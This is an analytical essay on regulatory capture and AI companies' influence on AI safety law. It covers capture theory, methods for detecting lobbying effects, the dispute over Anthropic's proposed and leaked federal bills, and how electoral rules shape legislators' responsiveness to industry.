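# Political Institutions and the AI Industry's Influence on AI Safety Law

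## Capture, particularistic policy and political institutions

AI safety legislation consists of binding rules meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, such as requirements that developers test a model, report on it, submit to audits or withhold it from release. The companies that would have to comply are few and work across borders. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta lobby in Washington, Brussels and London, often over the same kinds of clause, yet the resulting laws differ. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared several US state bills with the European Union's AI Act and other approaches up to June 2026. It found that governments were converging on the broad outline but still disagreed about key definitions and scope. Some of that disagreement must reflect what voters and officials in each place want, and some may reflect how easily companies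 can influence lawmakers. If the companies and their aims are much the same everywhere, a government that yields more than its neighbours probably differs from them in some other way. One possibility is its political institutions: how the country elects its legislators, how firmly parties control them, how many people can stop a bill, who pays for campaigns and what rules bind lobbyists.

### What counts as capture

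Regulatory capture is the usual name for a government's yielding too much to an industry. Most writers trace the idea to the Chicago economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), though he never used the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Stigler thought that industries as a rule acquire the regulation they live under, and that it is "designed and operated primarily" for their benefit. On his account, an industry buys regulation from a political party in exchange for the two things a party needs, votes and resources. The industry may get a subsidy, a barrier against new rivals, a handicap on substitute products or a legally fixed price.

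Stigler's best evidence came from limits on the size and weight of trucks, which every American state had by the early 1930s. Railways were losing freight to trucks, so they had an interest in tight limits. Stigler found looser limits on four-wheel trucks in states with many trucks on farms, in states with long average rail hauls (where trucks competed less with trains) and in states with good roads. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation among 48 states. A second test, on the year states began to license barbers, lawyers and other occupations, gave much weaker results, with more than half of the coefficients statistically insignificant.

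Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's theory, later corrected it. In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he observes that industries often, perhaps mainly, resist the creation of regulation, as they resisted the labour reforms of the New Deal and the social regulation of the 1970s. Once the regulation exists, they usually play a prominent part in how the agencies run it.

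Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture* (2006) reviewed the theory and evidence since Stigler, including work on officials who move to jobs in industry, lobbying by supplying information, and coercive pressure. Drawing on his review, *Regulation and Regulatory Capture* defines capture as a process by which regulated firms influence and manipulate the authorities that are supposed to supervise them. This definition does not require proof that the public lost anything.

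Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter test for capture. They use the term only where an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own, in law or in application. Anyone alleging capture must therefore state a model of the public interest that others could show to be wrong. They must also show that policy moved from that interest towards the industry's, and that the industry pushed for this deliberately, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change. Evidence that a firm gained from a rule is not enough, because officials can favour firms by accident, by mistake or as a by-product of serving everybody.

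Carpenter and Moss have good reason to insist on a strict test. For decades writers cited as evidence of capture an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president to keep the new Interstate Commerce Commission and make use of it. The letter shows what Olney expected the commission to become, but not that the railways ever controlled it. Another textbook case was the American radio regulator's refusal in 1927 to widen the broadcast band. Moss and a co-author went back to the record and found essentially no evidence of capture, and that listeners and manufacturers had supported the decision along with the broadcasters. The strict test will miss some real cases, as Carpenter and Moss concede.

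Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's influence causes policy on that industry to serve its interest at the public's expense. Industry influence is a broader term for any policy change that companies cause, whether or not it harms the public.

Capture can be strong or weak, as Moss and Carpenter explain in *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of the same book. Let *B* be the benefits of a regulation, *K* its costs, *C* the loss that capture causes, and *η* the smallest net benefit at which the regulation is worth having. If the regulation would be worth having without capture, so that *B* − *K* is at least *η*, then capture is strong when *B* − *K* − *C* falls below *η* and weak otherwise. Suppose a testing law would bring benefits of 10 at a cost of 4, and *η* is zero. Lobbying by companies could then reduce the law's value by up to 6, and the law would still be worth having. Moss and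 Carpenter suspect that most real cases of capture are weak.

Stigler mostly had in mind firms that want regulation because it keeps rivals out. Carpenter and Moss add corrosive capture, in which firms get rules or enforcement weakened, and which they believe is now more common. In AI policy, Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that the largest technology companies would shape any AI-specific statute and use it to entrench themselves, while people who want strong safety rules fear corrosive capture. The law professor Cary Coglianese, in The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, notes that the left tends to see capture in weak laws and the right in strict ones that burden small firms. Both kinds can occur together, since a large developer could lobby for lighter duties and also prefer them in a form that its smaller competitors can't afford.

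### What capture is not

Influence is harder to observe than lobbying because showing it requires estimating what officials would have done had nobody lobbied them. Studies that count AI companies' influence tactics therefore measure effort, and any effect has to be inferred. Even proven influence may fall short of capture. Coglianese imagines an industry that persuades a regulator to replace rules costing tens of billions of dollars with rules costing billions. The industry does better than it would have under the stricter draft, but it still pays billions more than it would without regulation. The public may also be better off if the stricter rules would have cost far more than they were worth.

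It is harder to say whether persuasion counts as capture. AI developers know things about their models that no ministry knows, and legislators who ask them for facts are doing their job properly. Moss and Carpenter report an argument by the political scientist Nolan McCarty that in complex fields, even regulators who pursue the public interest may make decisions that lean towards industry, because they need information that only business has. He argues that the public may still do better this way than under a ban or no regulation. James Kwak, a contributor to the same book, describes a less innocent version, cultural capture, in which regulators absorb the industry's view so thoroughly that they think advancing its agenda serves the public. Carpenter and Moss count this as capture only if it harms the public and the firms intended it.

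Corruption, meaning the illegal purchase of official favours, overlaps with capture, but either can occur without the other. Moss and Carpenter think that explicit purchases are the exception in the United States and that unspoken exchanges, through campaign contributions or the prospect of a later job, are more typical. Such exchanges are usually legal.

Others simply think light regulation is better. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that government authorise private bodies to certify AI developers who volunteer for oversight, and that certified developers be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. A company might well welcome that protection, but Ball's argument for the scheme is that a central regulator would adapt too slowly, and a legislator who finds this convincing is not captured. Dickinson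 also reaches a conclusion many companies would like, that there should be few or no AI statutes, but does so partly out of distrust of those companies.

These distinctions are hard to apply to AI because people disagree about what the public interest is. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests using the statutes that Congress has passed as one measure of it, so that capture means departure from statutory intent. That works for an agency carrying out an old statute, but not while the legislature is still deciding what the first statute should say, which is when much of the lobbying over AI safety takes place.

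### Who pays and who gains

Particularistic policy benefits a narrow group while everyone else shares the cost. Stigler's example is the American system of oil import quotas, which by his figures raised the amount paid for petroleum products by $5 billion or more a year. With a little over 200 million Americans at the time, that was roughly $25 each, too little to give most people a reason to learn about the quotas, let alone campaign against them, while refiners and producers gained enormous sums. The industry would have been just as well off with $2.5 billion in cash, but Stigler argues that it chose quotas because refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer to the business.

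A policy can be particularistic without being captured. The official reason for the quotas was national defence. If Congress had believed that reason and acted on it unprompted, the benefits would have been just as narrow, but there would have been no capture.

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson turned this reasoning into a grid. He classified policies by whether their costs fall on a few or on many, and whether their benefits do, and named each of the four combinations. DeLong's *Models of Regulation* (1982) sets out these names. The examples below come from Stanford GSB's teaching notes, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001).

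| Costs fall on | Benefits go to | Wilson's name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many | Many | Majoritarian politics | Welfare increases |
| A few | A few | Interest group politics | Telecommunications |
| Many | A few | Client politics | Rivers and harbours projects |
| A few | Many | Entrepreneurial politics | Closing a tax loophole |

A law that requires safety tests seems at first to belong in the bottom row. One example is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed. According to Carnegie Endowment (2024), it would have placed duties on developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train, or $10 million to fine-tune, and that passed certain thresholds of computing power. It aimed to prevent critical harms such as mass-casualty events and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A handful of companies would have borne the cost, and the benefit, if the tests worked,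 would have gone to people who could not know that the tests had protected them. Wilson called such politics entrepreneurial because somebody, here the state senator Scott Wiener, has to take up the cause of people who have not organised themselves.

The politics change once the bill is moving through the legislature. An amendment that exempts some models or softens a testing duty benefits a few developers and spreads the added risk over everybody, which is client politics. A safety law can therefore pass openly and with public support but lose much of its force in the drafting.

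*Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a teaching text on political analysis, rejects the axes of Wilson's grid, arguing that politics itself decides who bears costs and who benefits. It instead sorts issues by whether each side has organised effectively. Its example of a badly organised group is future victims of gun violence, who don't yet know who they are. Future victims of an AI accident are in the same position, but advocacy organisations can speak for them, and where those organisations are strong, the contest is closer to interest group politics. The text also says that politicians sometimes protect an unorganised public when voters could trace the harm back to them, because they fear the public's anger later.

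DeLong reports a different difficulty raised by the law professor Peter Schuck, which is that often nobody knows how the costs and benefits will fall. AI is close to a pure example. A testing law mostly imposes a cost on developers and their customers if the danger is small, but it protects nearly everyone if the danger is large. People who disagree about the size of the risk will therefore classify the same bill differently.

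### From institutions to the text of a law

Both of Stigler's tests explain laws by the strength of the interests in each state. Neither examines whether two states with the same interests but different political rules would have ended up with different laws. He remarked that the internal structure of parties would be fascinating to study but did not pursue it. His account of politicians nonetheless goes most of the way to explaining why political rules could matter. He argued that a legislator who refuses favours to ten large industries makes ten enemies who will work for a more obliging successor. The legislator can't make up the loss by winning over everyone who dislikes oil quotas, farm subsidies and unnecessary shipyards, because those people never form a single bloc. Politicians listen to those who can supply what they need, and what they need depends partly on the rules for winning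 and keeping office.

Political institutions shape what politicians need, and therefore whom they listen to. Those people then shape the text of the law.

Suppose two legislatures are debating the same testing bill, and a developer asks each for the same exemption. In the first, members raise their own campaign money and depend on a personal following. They have reason to meet a company that can finance a campaign or is building a data centre in their district, and may offer an amendment afterwards. In the second, the party pays for the campaign and chooses the candidates, so an individual member gains little by helping the company, which has to convince the party leadership. Leaders who answer to the whole country may be harder to convince, but if they agree, they bring all their members' votes with them. It therefore isn't obvious which legislature is more likely to grant the exemption.

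Any link in the chain of influence can fail. Politicians who need money may have plenty of other donors. They may also listen to a company they already agree with, so the meeting changes nothing. Wilson doubted that any single explanation could account for regulatory politics and gave much weight to ideas, including what officials had learned in college a decade or two earlier. The chain also continues after the vote, since a regulator can apply a strong law weakly.

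A government's vulnerability is how far its policy would move towards the industry's wishes for a given amount of industry effort. To judge it, one has to separate how much companies spend, whom they can reach, and how far those people respond. If companies win the same concession in two capitals after spending $10 million in one and $1 million in the other, the second government gave way far more easily. A third government might look immune only because companies were content with its existing law and never tried to change it.

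Political institutions also affect how companies spend money on influence. Where the law bans corporate donations, companies may spend the money on lobbyists or research grants instead. They have reason to spend most where they expect the best return, so heavy lobbying can be a result of institutions' vulnerability to influence as well as a cause of concessions.

Electoral rules help decide whether politicians advance by pleasing a narrow local constituency or their party. The theory of the personal vote rests on this difference, and *Particularism around the World* (Wallack, Gaviria and colleagues, 2003) provides a cross-country data set on it. Party discipline, a party's power to make its legislators keep to its announced position, decides whether companies can win legislators over one at a time. Veto points, stages at which a single actor can stop a bill, favour whoever prefers the status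 quo, which for a new safety law often means the companies. Access points are people or bodies with some power over a policy whom outsiders can lobby, and having more of them gives both the companies and their opponents more chances to be heard. Rules on election money limit what companies and their owners may spend on getting politicians elected, or leave it unlimited. Lobbying registers make contacts between lobbyists and officials public, and revolving-door rules restrict officials' moves into the industries they oversaw. Regulators and standards bodies fill in the technical detail that a legislature leaves open, often with the industry's help.

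Countries also differ in how much their economies depend on AI companies, how much pressure foreign governments put on them and how closely the public follows AI safety. A comparison that ignored these differences would overstate the effect of institutions. The comparison also makes sense only among democracies, because the argument starts from politicians who can lose their jobs at an election.

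## How industry influence on AI law is detected

To compare how far governments give way to AI companies, researchers first need evidence that the companies changed a law. So far they have mostly collected information about the companies' activity: who met whom, who paid for research, and which arguments officials later repeated. Two studies have mapped this activity in AI policy, one using interviews and the other using news reports.

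### Counting the channels

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, asked experts how companies influence US policy on general-purpose AI. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with a current and a former congressional staffer, academics and other researchers, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four of the interviews were with people at European organisations. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. They showed each interviewee a table of possible mechanisms and asked what was missing and which mechanisms mattered most in AI policy.

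| Channel | What companies do | Interviews that named it, of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems officials discuss, and supply default standards and measures | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, meet officials privately, hold dinners and panels | 13 |
| Influence in research | Fund or promote researchers, who may then influence officials | 10 |
| Information management | Choose what officials learn about the models and the companies | 9 |

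Ordinary lobbying counts as advocacy, which came second. Agenda-setting happens before this lobbying. Wei and colleagues give the example of a company that frames regulation as a matter for the businesses that use a model, leaving out the company that built it. If officials accept that framing, companies don't have to lobby against a testing duty for developers, because nobody proposes one.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, give an example of the research channel. In 2024 seventeen authors published an article arguing that AI risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers commit to strong measures. The article did not disclose that five of them had ties to for-profit companies. One was Meta's vice-president of AI research, and the others had co-founded AI or data companies. A note added in October 2024 stated that several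 authors had unlisted affiliations but did not name them. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 that year, he also asked for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". The resemblance doesn't show that the article or any company persuaded him, since he could have reached that view on his own. Casper and colleagues warn against jumping to conclusions about the people who call for evidence-based policy, who often disagree with one another.

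Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed did not believe US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured by industry. They worried that it could be in the future, and mostly expected capture to lead to weak rules or none. They also disagreed about what the public interest required, and together named 14 different goals for regulation. These are the opinions of a small group of well-placed people in early 2024, when there was little AI law to influence, and a table the researchers showed them may have prompted some of their answers.

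*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) uses news reports to study industry influence. The researchers listed 27 mechanisms of influence, based partly on research on tobacco, oil and pharmaceutical companies, and sorted them into five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicting involvement (such as an official owning part of a company), market influence, evasion of law, and influence over knowledge and public discourse. They then coded 100 articles. They drew 25 at random from a pool they had gathered themselves. The other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods, covering the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. To select these, they narrowed more than 24,000 search results to Reuters reports, then to 181 relevant articles, and then to the final 75.

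The researchers counted 249 instances of industry influence in the 100 articles, 79 in articles they selected themselves and 170 in Reuters reports. The most common category was influence over knowledge and discourse, found in 55 articles. It includes hyping a technology, playing down its risks, and cases where a government repeats the industry's framing. Evasion of law came next. Much of that category consists of companies breaking or stretching existing law on copyright, privacy, labour and competition, which may be serious misconduct but is not influence on a new statute.

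Birhane and colleagues call all 249 instances mechanisms of capture, but by Carpenter and Moss's strict test they are attempts at influence at most. The numbers also depend heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the researchers selected themselves and in 3% of the Reuters reports. The coding also required considerable judgement. Two people coded each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same for 44 and none of the same for 35, then discussed their differences and agreed on final labels.

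Counts like these are a weak basis for comparing countries. The articles contained ten cases of people moving between public office and industry, six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. But the original search had returned 10,691 results for the United States, 8,106 for the EU and 5,832 for Britain, so the differences may partly reflect how much journalists write about each place. The articles also don't give the number of officials who could have moved and didn't. Dickinson suggests a different basis for judging exposure, arguing that rapid innovation, companies' knowledge advantage and concentrated resources make AI especially prone to capture. The industry has these features wherever it operates, so they could explain why AI law is at greater risk than law in some other fields, but not why one government would yield more than another.

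The counts also do not show whether policy changed, and Birhane and colleagues state that their results do not bear on causal effects on regulation. Their coders would label a lobbying campaign the same way whether or not it changed a bill. The average number of mechanisms per article rose from about two in the first two periods to about three in early 2025, which could mean that companies were pressing harder, reporters had become more interested, or the political mood had changed. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) has the same limit. For that study, a single researcher analysed six US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 for the industry's ways of describing AI. A senator who describes AI as the industry does may have picked up that view from the industry or already held it.

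### Testing for an effect

The most direct test of influence is to compare a company's requests with successive drafts of a bill. This requires dated requests that are specific enough to recognise in the text, every draft of the bill, and a record of what everyone else asked for. It also requires the company's failed requests, because a company that asked for fifty changes and got two would seem more influential if only the two successes were counted.

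Such records are hard to get because companies make many of their requests in private. Public statements are a poor substitute, since many firms that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private, according to reports that Wei and colleagues cite. In October 2026 Politico obtained a confidential draft bill on advanced AI that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Researchers could now compare every later federal bill with this draft, but matching words would not show where the words came from. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays Politico's observation that the draft mirrors the language of California's AI laws, including SB 53. A congressional aide who copied the California statute could therefore produce much the same text as one who copied Anthropic's draft. A clause that existed only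 in Anthropic's draft and entered a bill after the sponsor had received it would be much better evidence.

Comparing drafts also misses agenda-setting. If companies have already persuaded everyone that developers need no testing duty, the first version of the bill won't contain one, and there will be nothing for them to remove. (Researchers can make a similar comparison for the written comments that companies send to regulators, the material of *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026).)

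Another test compares legislators' votes with the donations they received, but companies have good reason to give to politicians who already agree with them. Suppose a legislature has 50 members who are friendly to the industry and 50 who are hostile. Friendly members vote the industry's way 90% of the time and hostile ones 10% of the time, whether or not they receive donations. A company donates to 40 friendly members and 10 hostile ones. Of the 50 recipients, 36 + 1 = 37 will vote its way, or 74%. Of the 50 who got nothing, 9 + 4 = 13 will, or 26%. The 48-point gap looks like strong evidence that donations buy votes, but it comes entirely from the company's choice of recipients.

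The false gap disappears if the researcher compares only members who started with the same view. That requires a measure of each member's views from before the money arrived, usually earlier votes, but most legislatures have voted on AI safety too few times to provide one.

The same test can miss influence over a legislator who already agrees with the company. The legislator's vote won't change, but the company might supply a finished amendment and the facts to defend it, and the legislator might then introduce it when they would otherwise have done nothing. That is industry influence, though not necessarily capture. To detect it, a researcher would have to look for the added effort in amendments, hearings and committee work.

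A third possibility is to use a reform as a natural experiment. Suppose that state A abolishes its ban on corporate election spending while state B never had one, and that researchers score the strictness of each state's laws on some industry from 0 to 10. In state A the score falls from 6 to 4 after the reform, and in state B it falls from 6 to 5 over the same years. The estimated effect of the reform is

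(A after − A before) − (B after − B before) = (4 − 6) − (5 − 6) = −1.

Suppose a reform takes effect in state A but not in state B. Subtracting the change in B from the change in A removes whatever was happening in both states anyway. This assumes that A would have followed B's path without the reform, which is easier to believe when the state did not choose the reform itself. For example, the Supreme Court's 2010 Citizens United decision ended bans on corporate election spending in about half the American states on the same day. The comparison is much less reliable when a legislature tightens its lobbying law after a scandal, because the scandal may itself change how lawmakers treat companies.

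Researchers cannot compare AI safety laws before and after the Supreme Court's 2010 Citizens United decision, because no state had such a law at the time. They can study how the decision affected laws on other industries, but then have to argue that AI companies would behave similarly. Even a reliable estimate of industry influence in one country would not show whether that country is more vulnerable than another, because nobody has a measure of companies' efforts to influence law that is comparable between Washington and Brussels.

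### When companies ask for regulation

In the examples so far, companies want less law, but some of the largest AI developers say they want more. People disagree about whether their support for more law is capture.

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), argued that developers must slow the improvement of AI so that work on its risks can keep up. His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, posted on 30 November, set out principles for legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with employee-like access to the companies, a speed limit on AI that builds better AI, and measures to pace frontier AI development generally. Amodei suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one,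 and that the government have the power to block training or releases.

Leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also called for limits. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) took these appeals as an admission that the companies do not trust themselves or each other in an unregulated race. White House adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, according to the summary of their column in AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

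Sacks had been making similar arguments since September. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that he asked then why AI companies needed the government's approval to slow down. In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he described the fears about AI as "becoming a panic". His question has some merit, because if a company can slow down whenever it likes, a law only adds a requirement that its competitors slow down too. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggests that the companies may want regulation to cement their position and keep newcomers out. A former congressional staffer similarly told Wei and colleagues in 2024 that large companies may want the law to codify what they already do, so that competitors have to operate at the same level. Amodei's second essay fits that description, since it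 advertises Anthropic's voluntary adoption of some of the rules it proposes, as *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) points out.

But a company that sincerely believed in the rules would also adopt some of them early. In the September essay, Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture for supporting regulation. He also says that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. If he is right, a developer that slows down alone mostly lets less careful ones take the lead, which would answer Sacks's question. The rules would also bind Anthropic. As one of the leading developers, it would be among the first to wait out the 60 to 90 days and to face an order blocking a release.

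Some people who don't sell AI models want stricter rules than Amodei does. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) called Amodei's proposals a step in the right direction but argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then seeking an international agreement. It's hard to dismiss a rule as the leading company's way to hurt its rivals when independent critics think the rule is too mild on the leading company too.

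Other critics accept the need for regulation but object to who is designing it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is winning the race it proposes to slow, and asks whether the industry should police itself. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply the solution. Their complaint is more careful than Sacks's because it allows that the law could be good for the public.

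Under the definition of capture used here, Sacks's charge came too early. He made it within days of the essay, before any legislature had acted on the proposals, so no policy change could have harmed anybody. Wei and colleagues had already cautioned that accusations of capture can be premature while lawmakers are still debating. The charge is better read as a prediction that a law on Amodei's lines would protect the leading companies at the public's expense, and part of that prediction depends on whom the law would burden. Only three of the 17 interviews in Wei and colleagues' study touched on the use of AI policy to affect competition. One expert doubted the idea because AI companies had not yet commercialised their products, which is no longer true. Another thought entry barriers were irrelevant when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. That still seems right for a start-up,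 but a compulsory delay or an expensive audit could matter a good deal to a well-funded developer a year behind the leaders.

Anthropic's leaked draft bill drew almost the opposite accusation. According to Politico, it would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would inspect the companies, which could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and argued that the draft might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop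 than they are now. An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals sensible and said the company had been advocating them to lawmakers since June. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that after safety advocates objected, Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

Hashim is describing corrosive capture, while Sacks means the older kind Stigler described. A law that did both would do so through different clauses. Auditing duties might burden smaller rivals most, while a high threshold for blocking a release might protect the leading company. The two accusations therefore need separate tests. To test Sacks's, a researcher would estimate what each duty costs companies of different sizes. To test Hashim's, a researcher would compare the draft with the law that would otherwise apply, including the state AI laws it would override.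 In June, Anthropic had told Congress not to block state regulation without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026). Whether the company kept to that position depends on whether its own draft is rigorous.

Companies also lobby against each other. AI money now funds rival networks of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on US elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. When developers and investors take opposing sides on a safety bill, some company will get what it wanted however the vote goes, so a company's win is weak evidence that it influenced the result. Anyone alleging capture then has to name the particular companies whose interests were served, because the industry has no single interest. Opposing campaigns may also cancel out, leaving a law close to the one legislators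 would have passed without lobbying. A government could look hard to influence for years only because its companies disagreed, then give way quickly once they wanted the same thing.

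## Electoral rules and the personal vote

Even companies that agree on what they want need legislators with a reason to help them, and electoral rules affect which legislators have one. Candidates who win on their party's name have to keep the party happy, but those who depend on a personal vote, which is support won on their own reputation, have to become known for something. Helping a local employer is a traditional way to do that. Researchers have tested this reasoning mostly on tariffs and subsidies, so how well it explains AI law depends on how closely a softened safety rule resembles a tariff or subsidy.

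### When a personal reputation pays

Majoritarian rules give each seat to the candidate with the most votes in a district, and proportional rules give parties seats in proportion to their votes. Most studies of elections and trade policy sort countries into these two groups, but a candidate's personal reputation can matter a great deal or hardly at all in either. *Incentives to Cultivate a Personal Vote* (Carey and Shugart 1995) ranks electoral systems by how much it matters, using four variables. It scores three of them 0, 1 or 2, with a higher score where politicians have more reason to build a personal reputation.

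Ballot control is party leaders' power over who runs under the party's name. A system scores 0 if leaders pick the candidates and fix their order, 1 if leaders pick them but voters can choose among them, and 2 if leaders control neither, as when candidates qualify by winning a primary or collecting signatures. Vote pooling is the sharing of votes among candidates of the same party. The score is 0 if a vote for one candidate counts for the whole party, 1 if it counts only for a faction or can pass to other candidates, and 2 if it counts only for that candidate. The type of vote scores 0 if voters choose only a party, 1 if they can back several candidates, at once or in successive rounds, and 2 if they have a single vote for one candidate or faction, so that party colleagues compete for it.

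Three variables with three scores each give 27 combinations. Carey and Shugart discarded 13 as contradictory (voters who can choose only a party, for example, can't also reorder its candidates) and one more as implausible. To rank the remaining 13, they began with the system that scores 0 on all three variables and at each step looked for the change that would add least to the value of a personal reputation. These were judgements, and Carey and Shugart hoped some readers would dispute them. The table gives their examples, which are now over thirty years old, and omits ranks 6 to 8.

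| Rank | Electoral system | Ballot, pooling, votes | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Closed list, or one candidate chosen by the party; one round | 0, 0, 0 | Britain, Israel, Spain |
| 2 | The same with two rounds | 0, 0, 1 | France |
| 3 | Open list, several votes | 1, 0, 1 | Italy before 1993 |
| 4 | Transferable vote, party picks candidates | 1, 1, 1 | Australia |
| 5 | Open list, single vote | 1, 0, 2 | Chile, Poland |
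| 9 | Open list, single vote, leaders don't control nominations | 2, 0, 2 | Finland |
| 10 | Plurality after a primary | 2, 2, 1 | US Congress |
| 11 | Single vote for one candidate in a multi-seat district, party picks candidates | 1, 2, 2 | Japan until 1993, Taiwan |
| 12 | Personal lists | 2, 1, 2 | Colombia |
| 13 | Single vote for one candidate, leaders don't control nominations | 2, 2, 2 | Philippines |

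Britain and the United States both elect their lower houses by plurality in single-member districts, yet they are nine places apart in the ranking. British party leaders can block any candidate they reject from running under the party's name. American voters choose the nominees in primaries, so a member of Congress can defy the leadership and still be the party's candidate next time.

The fourth variable is district magnitude, the number of legislators elected from one district. Carey and Shugart kept it out of the ranking because it has opposite effects under closed and open lists. A longer closed list makes each candidate a smaller part of what voters are choosing. On an open list of 20, each candidate has to stand out from 19 colleagues, so a longer list makes a personal reputation more valuable. The number of rivals within the party matters as well as the number of seats. Brazilian parties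 could nominate up to 1.5 candidates per seat, while Finnish parties could nominate only one per seat.

Carey and Shugart cautioned that only the order of the ranks has meaning, not the distances between them. The ranking covers electoral rules alone, and they expected personal reputations to count for more in presidential systems, where the government's survival does not depend on legislators voting together. They also did not assume that politicians build reputations by bringing money to their districts, since film stars and athletes win seats on fame.

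Where candidates compete through favours, campaigns become expensive and candidates look for private money to fund them. Carey and Shugart suggested that protecting domestic producers from imports would help politicians win the loyalty of special interests and raise campaign funds. They pointed to Italy, which long kept far more protection and state ownership than its European partners. But they called these suggestions "very tentative" and noted that Venezuela had a great deal of corruption without electoral rules that encourage favours.

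### Rival predictions

Most theorists who predict more favours under majoritarian rules start from district size. The economists Persson and Tabellini argue that a legislator from a small district gains more by cultivating a narrow group. Under proportional rules, with larger districts, parties do better with programmes that benefit large parts of the population. In their survey of the evidence, they complicate this by linking corruption to details such as the ballot and district size, and government spending to the broad division between majoritarian and proportional rules. Persson (2003), in *Consequences of Constitutions*, found that proportional elections raise spending indirectly, through the parties and kinds of government they produce.

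In 2005 the economists Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman reached a similar prediction with a different model, in which a governing party that holds two of three districts protects the industries in those two.

Ronald Rogowski and Mark Kayser predicted the reverse in 2002, because a party that loses votes tends to lose more seats under majoritarian rules than under proportional ones. Suppose a party in a 600-seat parliament can do an industry a favour in return for $10 million, but the favour will annoy enough consumers to lose the party one percentage point of the vote. Under proportional rules the party loses about 6 seats. Under majoritarian rules it could lose 18, because many districts may be close. A party willing to lose up to 10 seats for the money would take the deal under proportional rules and refuse it under majoritarian ones. In *Electoral Systems and Real Prices around the World*,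 Chang, Kayser and colleagues (2012) apply the argument to legislators' regulations in general, with majoritarian rules favouring consumers and proportional rules favouring producers.

The example assumes that the party wants the money for something other than winning votes. If it spent all $10 million on advertising, the extra votes would also bring three times as many seats under majoritarian rules. The party would then accept whenever the advertising won back more votes than the favour lost, whatever the electoral system. This assumption seriously limits how well the example applies to the AI industry, whose money goes into election campaigns.

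People also disagree about whether a personal vote makes politicians easier or harder to influence. Some argue that candidates who compete with their own colleagues need more money and so listen more to those who have it. Others argue that voters who can choose among a party's candidates can vote out a legislator who serves lobbyists and still support the party. In *Electoral Personalism and Economic Policy*, Kselman (2012) models legislators who divide their effort between their constituents and their own interests, depending on whether voters would notice. In the model, when most voters are firmly attached to a party, even an open list produces only slightly more constituency service than other systems. By that reasoning, a legislator in a very safe seat may have little use for local favours, whatever the ballot type.

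### Evidence from trade and subsidies

Rogowski and Kayser's prediction has held up best in data on prices. In *Electoral Systems and Real Prices*, Rogowski, Chang and Kayser report that the original 2002 test associated single-member districts with prices about 10% lower in the average OECD country, after allowing for the usual explanations of price differences. The effect remained when they compared each of 23 OECD countries with itself from 1970 to 2000, using electoral reforms in France, Italy, Japan and New Zealand as the contrast. In a later book chapter of the same title, Chang, Kayser and colleagues (2012) describe the 2002 test as only a plausibility check, so the panel study is the main evidence. *Do Majoritarian Electoral Systems Favor Consumers* (2012) used a more direct measure, agricultural policy alone, and its results were largely consistent with the prediction. Prices are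 an indirect measure of influence, though, because they also reflect transport costs, market size and consumer tastes.

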